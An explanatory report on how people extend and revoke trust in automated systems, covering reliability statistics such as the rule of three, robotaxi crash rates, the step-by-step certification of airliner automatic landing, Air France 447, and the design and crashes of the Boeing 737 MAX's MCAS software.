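# How trust in automated systems has been expanded and revoked, from autopilots to AI agents

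## What it means to trust a machine with a task

In this report, trust in an automated system means the authority people give it to act without a person approving or supervising each step. People have extended that authority gradually and sometimes taken it back after accidents. They have done so with airliner autopilots, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, airborne collision avoidance, driverless metros, automated stock trading, Tesla's driving software, robotaxis, AI coding agents and the agents that AI laboratories run on their own systems. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. A permission prompt is an agent's request for a person's approval before it takes an action.

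### Authority and confidence

Most research on trust in machines treats it as a feeling. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as a person's attitude that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from this attitude. An operator may trust a machine but not rely on it, for example because there is no time to switch it on. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. One of their examples of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. An example of distrust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

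Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named both errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often because of too many false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the people who have to work with it. Abuse is closest to the present subject because it describes a bad decision about authority, while misuse and disuse describe how users behave after someone else has made that decision.

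A machine can easily have authority without people's confidence, or the reverse. A nervous passenger on a driverless train still travels under the machine's control, and an engineer who thinks highly of a program may have no permission to run it. Authority also leaves traces, such as a certificate, a permit or a changed setting, so it is usually possible to tell when it grew and who withdrew it, which is much harder to do for confidence.

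### How authority grows, and who grants it

The owner of a robot lawn mower might spend the first week letting it cut her fenced back lawn on dry afternoons while she watches. From there, its authority can grow in four ways. She can let it do more, such as spread fertiliser. She can let it work in more conditions, such as at night, in the rain, or on the front lawn beside the road. She can stop watching. Finally, the town can buy two hundred of the same model for its parks. This doesn't change what any single mower may do, but a fault in the shared software would now be present in all two hundred.

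A machine's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it may act (places, weather, speeds, tasks). An expansion is a decision that lets a machine do more, act in more conditions, or work with less supervision. Running more copies also counts as an expansion, because it increases the amount of action that nobody is watching. A revocation removes some or all of the machine's authority, as when the owner of a robotic mower finds an injured hedgehog and stops letting the mower run at night. A restoration returns authority, often in a narrower form than before, as when she later allows mowing until ten in the evening.

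The owner in the chair is a human fallback, a person whose job is to notice a failure and take over, which is harder than it looks. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) describes research on driver assistance in which drivers were more likely to turn to other things when the car did more of the driving, and then knew less about the road and responded worse to alerts. Ordinary buyers also tend to lack the training that professional operators get for handling automation failures. So a machine may have considerably more authority in practice than its instructions suggest, because its supervisor has stopped paying attention.

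Several parties can grant or withdraw authority. A regulator can license or ground a whole class of machines. The maker decides what the software is able to do, and can change that overnight with an update. An operator, such as an airline or the town with its mowers, chooses where and when the machine runs. The user switches it on or answers the permission prompt. These parties need not agree. A maker can ship a function that no regulator has looked at, and a user can keep a function switched off even if everyone else has approved it.

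### Four kinds of evidence

Whoever decides whether to trust a machine with a task needs some reason to think it will fail rarely enough. The reasons fall into four kinds: tests, an operating record, comparison with human performance, and engineering analysis against a standard fixed in advance.

In an engineering analysis, specialists check a design against requirements set in advance, because a company that sets them afterwards can choose ones its product already meets. Analysis can catch a fault that might take decades to show up in use, but it works best on simple parts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observed that engineers lacked the means to prove the design of machine-learning software correct. They also noted that self-driving cars normally carry simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe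 stop, which conventional methods could verify.

People test a system either to find its faults or to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares these purposes to driving practice, where the instructor keeps going back to the manoeuvres the learner gets wrong, and the driving exam, where the examiner wants to find out how the candidate drives. Like the instructor, developers looking for faults choose hard and suspicious cases, so the share of those cases that fail is a poor guide to how often the product will fail in ordinary use. The number of faults is also a poor guide, because some faults very rarely cause a failure. The paper cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years.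 Repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

An operating record is the count of failures over a known amount of real use. Engineers make a proven-in-use argument when they cite this record to justify using an existing product in a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation for the two highest safety levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. The changes need documenting because a record belongs to a particular version of a machine.

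Human performance provides a standard for judging an automated system's record. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven without a human driver, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Robotaxi operators have to report any contact that causes damage or injury, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo adjusted the human figure upward. It also reweighted that figure toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's figures describe its own product, but a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap in the same direction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives that study's rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

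### The rule of three

How much use without a failure is enough? Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is under 5%, then a clean run would be a surprising thing to see from a machine that bad, and one can rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence. The boundary lies where

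(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the failure rate after n trials without a failure is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Drug-safety specialists use the rule too, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial suffers a given side effect, the drug may still cause it in as many as one patient in 500. This bound assumes that investigators looked properly for the side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search was.

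As Zhao and colleagues explain, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. It is not the probability that the machine is safe. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how safe the machine was likely to be before the run began.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a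 death. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the fleet's death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, or some 210 times the human rate.

And 275 million is the optimistic figure. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would, on average, be involved in three deaths over that distance, so it has only a 5% chance of a clean run. To have an 80% chance, it would need to be about thirteen times safer than the average driver. One death along the way raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out two more demanding questions, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes:

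| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

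Robotaxi comparisons rely on injuries because, as the table's columns show, injuries are common enough to count. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the table's first cell. This doesn't settle how the cars compare on deaths, because the figure in that cell assumes no deaths occurred, and Waymo's published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. The evidence on injuries is far stronger.

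Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects to the assumption of a hundred-car fleet, calling the 400 years it would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". Jones calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is hardly a test before release, because the decision to trust them would have to be made before the evidence was available.

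The human death rate also changes. *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), by the transport research group TRIP, puts it at 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that it had fallen to 1.02 in the first half of 2026. A car needs about 217 million miles without a death to meet the standard at the first rate and about 294 million at the second, so the same car could meet the standard of one year and miss that of another.

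### When the machine or its surroundings change

The derivation multiplies the same (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if the same machine meets the same mix of conditions on every trial. Zhao and colleagues point out that makers update the software in test cars and move the cars to new places, and either change can alter the failure rate. Miles driven before a large update describe a version of the car that is no longer on the road. Even without such changes, the miles are not fully independent. Neighbouring miles share a road, weather and traffic, so a million miles can provide much less information than a million independent trials.

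Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher whom Jones quotes in the same post, accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every mile counts in full, it will also fail when some miles count for less.

When a system's operating conditions change, assessors often keep all of its old record or discard all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) shows how to keep part of it, using the example of a car that goes from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor begins 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one driving scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit those beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter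 scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous. The example assumes that the car itself doesn't change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

A trust ladder is a way to plan around this shortage of evidence. It gives a machine more authority in steps, each with a condition for moving up and ideally one for moving down. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) sets out the logic for airliners. Tests before certification might include a thousand flights, while an aircraft type may go on to make hundreds of millions. The tests cannot justify trusting the aircraft for all of those flights, but combined with engineering analysis, they can justify trusting a small fleet for its first six months. The record from those months is then used to justify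 flying a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The record from one step counts only in part if the next step also takes the machine into new conditions.

The condition for reducing trust is harder to write than the condition for extending it, because the worst failures are too rare to guide the decision. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a developer who suspects a car is unacceptably dangerous should not wait for several fatal crashes before acting. It recommends tracking near misses from the first small deployment onward. If near misses are much more common than crashes, a company that finds and corrects their causes can gain confidence faster than losses accumulate.

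## Autopilots and automatic landing in airliners

An autopilot steers an aircraft without a pilot's hands on the controls. The first one, built more than a century ago, only kept the wings level. By the 1960s, airliner autopilots could hold height and heading for hours. This was fairly safe, because a crew at cruising height usually has time to notice a fault and take over. Just above a runway in fog, the crew has only a second or two to do so and can see almost nothing. Regulators allowed autopilots to control landings in small steps, mostly between 1965 and 1975, and flight tests alone could not provide the evidence they needed.

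### From clear weather to fog

During the Second World War, British bombers sometimes returned to find every airfield covered in fog, and crews died trying to land. After the war, smoky winter fogs could close Heathrow for days. The British government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 to work on the problem. Pilots already had the instrument landing system, which uses two radio beams to mark the line of the runway and the slope down to it, but the beams were too imprecise to follow below about 200 feet. BLEU laid mile-long cables on both sides of a runway to mark the centreline more exactly, and built a radio altimeter that could distinguish heights two feet apart. It demonstrated a complete automatic landing in July 1950, and better aerials for the radio beams later made the cables unnecessary. In December 1962, the aviation minister Julian Amery told Parliament that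 there had been more than 10,000 safe automatic landings (Hansard, 1962).

The air force's nuclear bombers used the system before any airline did. Amery gave the civil timetable in an answer in July 1964 (Hansard, 1964). Airlines would begin automatic landings with passengers in 1967, at first only in adequate visibility, and by 1969 they should have enough experience to land blind.

The airlines started sooner, by automating part of the landing. Shortly before touchdown, an aircraft must flare, or raise its nose to slow the descent. On 3 June 1965 the Air Registration Board (ARB), Britain's airworthiness regulator, approved automatic flares in the Trident, a three-engined jet flown by British European Airways (BEA). A week later, eighty passengers experienced one at Heathrow, according to the trade journal item *Ear-to-ground* (1965). The autopilot controlled the descent while a pilot who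 could see the runway kept the aircraft lined up by hand.

Popular histories often wrongly describe this as a fully automatic landing. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* (2026), for example, says the aircraft landed that day without either pilot touching the controls. In November 1965, however, the next aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that a completely automatic system still needed more research before anyone could certify it (Hansard, 1965). A detailed chronology in *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion among aviation enthusiasts and former airline staff, dates the Trident's first automatic touchdown with passengers to 16 May 1967. Pan American had claimed one at New York that February.

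France was the first country to use automatic landing in fog, with the Caravelle, a twin-engined jet. The evidence gathered before certification in 1967 included 10,000 automatic approaches and 3,500 automatic touchdowns, according to *Trident Autoland*, another discussion on the same forum. In November 1968 the domestic airline Air Inter received permission to use the system. On 9 January 1969 one of its Caravelles landed automatically at Paris-Orly with passengers aboard, under a cloud base of 20 metres and with visibility of 200 metres. Air Inter made seven more such landings that day.

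Britain missed Amery's date. In February 1971, BEA's Tridents could land automatically only if the captain had the runway in sight from a height of at least 100 feet (*The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings*, 1971). By then the airline had spent about £6 million on the equipment, according to one MP, but the Trident was not approved to land in thick fog until 1972.

### The landing categories

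The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, had divided bad-weather landings into categories in the mid-1960s. Each has a decision height, at which the pilot must either see enough to land or climb away, and a minimum runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway. The original limits were:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range | What the crew needs to see |
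|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 800 metres | Enough to land by eye from 200 feet |
| II | 100 feet | 400 metres | Enough to land, or watch the autopilot land, from 100 feet |
| IIIA | none | 200 metres | The runway, in the last phase of the landing |
| IIIB | none | 50 metres | Enough to taxi |
| IIIC | none | none | Nothing |

Regulators have since lowered several of the visibility figures, to 550 metres for Category I and 300 metres for Category II. They could also set stricter limits than those in the table. The Trident's 1975 approval for Category IIIB specified a decision height of 12 feet and a visibility of 75 metres, according to the aviation site 50SKYSHADES. Airlines have never used Category IIIC in normal service, partly because a crew that lands without seeing anything still has to taxi to the terminal.

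A landing category covers more than the aircraft's equipment. The airport needs suitable beams and lights, the crew needs training, and the airline needs its own permission. The same autopilot could therefore be allowed to do more at one airport than at another. In July 1969 Heathrow, Gatwick and Prestwick could support automatic Trident landings down to 600 metres, according to Hansard (1969), while Manchester was not due to reach that standard until 1970.

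### One fatal accident in ten million landings

The British target was that automatic landing should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. British engineers put the rate for ordinary landings at about one in a million, so automatic landing had to be roughly ten times safer. The work behind the target goes back to at least March 1960, when Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote a paper for an ARB committee on how reliable the equipment would have to be (cited in Howard, 1992, *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier*).

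Flight tests could not prove that the system met this target. By the rule of three, the number of landings without a fatal accident needed for 95% confidence is

n ≈ 3 / (1/10,000,000) = 30 million

The 10,000 safe landings made by the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) ruled out only a fatal accident rate above about one in 3,300, which is 3,000 times the target of one in 10 million. Service experience also provided too little evidence. The Trident fleet had made some 50,000 automatic landings in fifteen years by 1980, and at that pace it would have taken 9,000 years to make the 30 million safe landings needed to show that the target had been met.

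The ARB set the target but left open how manufacturers should show that they had met it. Mayes (1968), an engineer at Smiths Industries, which made the Trident's autopilot, reported in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements for blind landing still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. The ARB did not want to "devise arbitrary rules and regulations" for something so new. Manufacturers and regulators settled on a combination of measured landings, analysis of failures, and a record built up in better weather.

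### Measuring the scatter

Engineers can learn much more from safe landings by measuring where the wheels touch down than by counting only accidents, because the spread of the touchdown points can be used to estimate how often an aircraft would miss the runway. Charnley, then head of BLEU, compared automatic and manual landings this way in *Blind Landing* (1959) and concluded that the automatic system landed more precisely than pilots did. A Trident crew member quoted by 50SKYSHADES remembered two black marks on a Heathrow runway where all the Tridents had touched down.

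Suppose an aircraft's wheels leave the runway if it lands more than 60 feet to either side of the centreline, and fifty test landings have a standard deviation of 10 feet. The edge is then six standard deviations away. If the landings follow a bell curve, the chance of missing the runway is about two in a billion, far better than the target.

This estimate is weak because it depends heavily on the measured spread, and fifty landings determine a standard deviation only to within about 20%. If the true standard deviation is 12 feet, the edge is five standard deviations away and the chance rises to about six in ten million, which is nearly 300 times higher and misses the target. The estimate also assumes a bell curve, but a rare gust or a distorted radio beam can produce a landing that doesn't fit that curve.

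So the tests need to cover the conditions that change the spread. Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023) lists weight, centre of gravity, wind, altitude and runway slope among them, and describes the number of approaches needed as very large. Manufacturers now simulate most of the combinations, after checking the simulator against real flights.

### Spare channels

Good average accuracy does not protect an airliner if its autopilot fails ten feet above the runway. Engineers therefore listed each component that could fail, estimated how often it would fail, and worked out which combinations of failures would cause a crash. They then added spare channels, which are complete sets of equipment that each calculate the same commands.

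Take an autopilot channel that fails once in 1,000 hours, and suppose that any loss of the autopilot in the last 30 seconds of a landing is fatal. The chance that a single channel fails in that time is

p = (1/1,000) × (30/3,600) ≈ 1 in 120,000

which is more than 80 times the British target. Adding a second channel lets the system detect a fault, because the two outputs disagree, but not identify the faulty channel. The autopilot can only disconnect and leave the aircraft to the pilot. This is called fail-passive, and it suits a pilot who can see the runway. With three channels, the two that agree can outvote the third and finish the landing. The system is then fail-operational, and loses control only if two of the three channels fail within the 30 seconds:

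3 × p² ≈ 1 in 5 billion

The Trident used three channels for landing in fog. The VC10, a long-range British jet, used two self-monitoring channels. The Caravelle used only one, which the forum chronology attributes partly to its gentle handling near the ground. International practice settled on fail-operational systems for visibility below 400 metres, but around 1979 *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions* (Brown and Gurney) asked whether improved displays and a better understanding of fog justified a less demanding rule. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later accepted some fail-passive systems for Category IIIA, according to one of its orders to staff (FAA).

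Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. Three identical channels that share a power supply, a design error or a bad radio signal can all go wrong together, and then the risk is closer to p than to 3p². Failure analysis also misses anything the analysts leave off the list or misjudge, a problem that came up again with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Regulators later used the same kind of arithmetic for whole aircraft. Lloyd and Tye's 1982 handbook for the British regulator, quoted in a mailing-list post titled *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, assumes that an airliner may have up to 100 possible catastrophic failures. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flying hour, their combined chance is one in ten million per hour.

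### A hundred landings before the next step

The FAA made permission to land automatically in lower visibility depend on an airline's operating record. Under its *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971), an airline whose equipment, crews and maintenance met the standard could begin automatic landings in visibility as low as 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). The FAA would consider lowering the limit to 700 feet only after the airline had made 100 successful landings on ordinary flights over at least six months. Crews filled in a form for every attempt, including abandoned ones, and the FAA decided whether any failures required more landings.

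By the rule of three, 100 landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3%, so they can't establish that the risk is as low as one in ten million. The landings were meant to catch ordinary problems that the analysis had assumed would not occur, such as poor maintenance, confused crews or interference at a particular airport.

In 1973 the FAA also required airlines to check the failure analysis against their operating records. For a year after approval, an airline had to report its satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches every month. Twice a year it had to compare how often components failed with the rates the designers had assumed. If a component did worse, the FAA office responsible for the design was notified and could review the system. This check was practical for airlines because a year or two of service could reveal that a component expected to fail once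 in 10,000 hours was failing once in 1,000.

The FAA also required an alert height for each landing, at most 100 feet above the touchdown zone. If a required channel failed above that height, the crew had to abandon the approach. If one failed below it, the aircraft could continue on the remaining equipment, because by then climbing away might be riskier than landing.

Landings in clear weather were good evidence of how an autopilot would perform in fog, because it follows radio signals, which fog hardly affects, and the air in thick fog is usually calm. Moving from one category to the next changed what the pilot could see far more than it changed the autopilot's task. BEA therefore used flight recorders on its Tridents to collect evidence towards Category III while the fleet was still approved only for Category II.

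Automatic landing can be less trustworthy in clear weather than in fog. In fog, controllers keep other aircraft away from the radio beams that guide the landing, but in clear weather they often don't. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich in weather that did not require those precautions. An aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the runway onto the grass. No one was seriously injured.

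### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Regulators also relaxed in steps the limit on how far a twin-engine airliner could fly from the nearest suitable airport. From 1953 the American limit was 60 minutes at the aircraft's speed on one engine. As jet engines became more reliable, the FAA allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Its benchmark was about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit. Shutdowns, unlike fatal accidents, were common enough for their rate to be measured. An airline normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before moving to 180. If one engine stops, the chance that the other stops during a two-hour diversion at the first rate is 2 × 0.05/1,000, or one in 10,000. For a three-hour diversion at the second rate, it is 3 × 0.02/1,000, or about one in 17,000. The longer diversion is therefore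 safer, provided that the engines fail independently and don't, for example, share contaminated fuel. In 1995 the Boeing 777 received the 180-minute limit before it had carried any paying passengers, based on analysis and an extended test programme.

### Air France 447 and flying by hand

By the 2000s, autopilots flew most of a typical airline flight, and pilots had less practice for when they had to take over. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the nose is too high. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,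 killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

The autopilot had disconnected as designed, but the pilots failed as its backup. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, David Woods, a professor who studies how people work with complex systems, told a meeting that researchers had recognized the erosion of pilots' skills as a problem since 1996.

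In January 2013, after finding an increase in handling errors, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. This was only a partial retreat from automation, because the alert was advice, no regulator reduced what an autopilot was allowed to do, and automatic landing in fog continued as before. Not all airlines followed the advice. In a pilot survey by the International Air Transport Association, reported by AirlineRatings, only 36% of respondents said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, and 92% wanted more training for unexpected changes between automatic and manual flight.

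A pilot who practises hand flying on a passenger flight may fly less precisely than the autopilot would. Simulators avoid that risk, but a crew in a simulator expects something to go wrong.

### One pilot at the controls

Early airliners needed five crew in the cockpit, and automation helped remove the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Both would be back for the arrival. Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, describes the idea in Aerospace America as a first step towards flights with a single pilot. On long routes it would let two pilots do the work of four. The American pilots' union opposes it, arguing that a second rested pilot provides safety that current automation can't match.

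A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rejected the proposal for present cockpits because the evidence could not show that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two, which was the required standard. A pilot alone might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing. The resting colleague might take minutes to wake fully and understand an emergency. In the meantime, nobody would catch the first pilot's mistakes or share the work. The excellent safety record of modern airliners doesn't show that one pilot would be as safe, because those aircraft fly with two pilots at the controls, and much of what the second one prevents never appears in accident statistics.

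Simpson argues that an airliner with one pilot must be able to land itself safely if that pilot collapses. Some small aircraft can already do this. Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, chooses an airport, makes the radio calls, lands, and stops the engine. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. Garmin and its partners made roughly 800 test landings before certification. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was probably below about one in 270. No airline could accept a failure rate of one in 270 for routine landings, but it would give passengers whose only pilot is unconscious a very good chance of landing safely.

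The automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system started automatically, flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, landed, and shut down the engines. It announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated. But according to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and had decided to leave the system in control.

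## The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could lower the aircraft's nose without any command from the crew. Pilots know about automatic landing and choose when to use it, but most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, which operated only while they were flying by hand. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to lower the nose repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

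### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a new, more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided to put larger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new engines had to go farther forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Near a stall, and in tight turns at speed, the control column became easier to pull back than American rules allow. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it used software instead.

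MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose from moment to moment with the elevator, a hinged surface at the stabilizer's rear edge, by pulling or pushing the column. The whole stabilizer can also tilt, and if it tilts far enough, the elevator can no longer counteract it. The original system worked like this:

1. The flight-control computer read the angle of attack from one of two sensors on the sides of the nose, using the left one on one flight and the right one on the next.
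2. If the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second.
3. It stopped after at most 2.5 degrees, or about nine seconds.
4. A pilot could override it with a switch on the control wheel. Releasing the switch reset the system, and if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

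MCAS stopped pushing the nose down once the angle-of-attack reading fell, but if the sensor was stuck at a high reading, the software could keep activating until the crew cut power to the stabilizer motor. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations without any correction, the control column was too heavy to move.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

The fullest public account of the design is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by staff of the committee's Democratic majority. The first version of MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to lower speeds because test pilots had found poor handling near the stall. The stabilizer has less effect at lower speeds, so Boeing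 raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a US Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the column.

Boeing's managers approved the larger limit on 30 March 2016. A few hours later Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, arguing that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

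Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had designed the MAX so that existing 737 pilots could switch to it without simulator training. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, staff feared that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an older system. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. An international panel of regulators found that separate groups at the FAA had received the information in fragments, so staff there could not easily see what the whole system might do.

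Boeing also did not update its safety assessment to match the redesign. It had finished its failure analysis before the limit rose and decided not to repeat it, and one hazard table still gave the old limit. Engineers had listed a false angle-of-attack reading as a possible failure but had not analysed it, and they judged repeated MCAS activation to be no worse than a single one. In December 2015 one engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the system, told the committee that he had not known it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

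Angle-of-attack sensors are exposed to birds and boarding bridges. CNN, cited by the committee, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing relied on the crew as the backup, assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation of the software within about four seconds and treat it as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already trained for. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Six internal documents recorded this, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.

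A real crew would also have more to deal with than that test pilot did. A false angle-of-attack reading could set off a stall warning that shakes the column, along with warnings about speed and altitude. American accident investigators found that Boeing had never tested how these alerts together would affect a pilot's response. An alert warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

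The FAA was poorly placed to notice these gaps. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees checked the work on the agency's behalf. It then also delegated to Boeing the final approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS.

### The two crashes

The MAX entered service in May 2017. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Investigators could not confirm that Lion Air's mechanic had tested it properly. During the flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem, and on his instructions the crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings to the mechanics but did not tell them that the crew had used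 the switches.

The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

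### Why the aircraft kept flying between the crashes

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews how to respond if the stabilizer moved unexpectedly but did not mention MCAS. According to the FAA (2020), the directive was an interim measure, and the agency also told Boeing to change the software. Later that month, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the fix might take about six weeks.

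FlightGlobal reports that the FAA had completed a risk analysis by 3 December. The agency projected 15.4 fatal accidents over the life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS, even with the directive in force. The House Transportation Committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45.

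The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the immediate question was how likely another crash was before then. The projection allows a rough estimate. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the accident rate would be

15.4 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 per 9,400 aircraft-years

The fleet had reached 387 aircraft by March. Over seven months, that many aircraft would fly about 226 aircraft-years, so the chance of another fatal crash was

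226 / 9,400 ≈ 1 in 40

That is a high risk for a known fault in an airliner, but it may have looked tolerable for a short wait.

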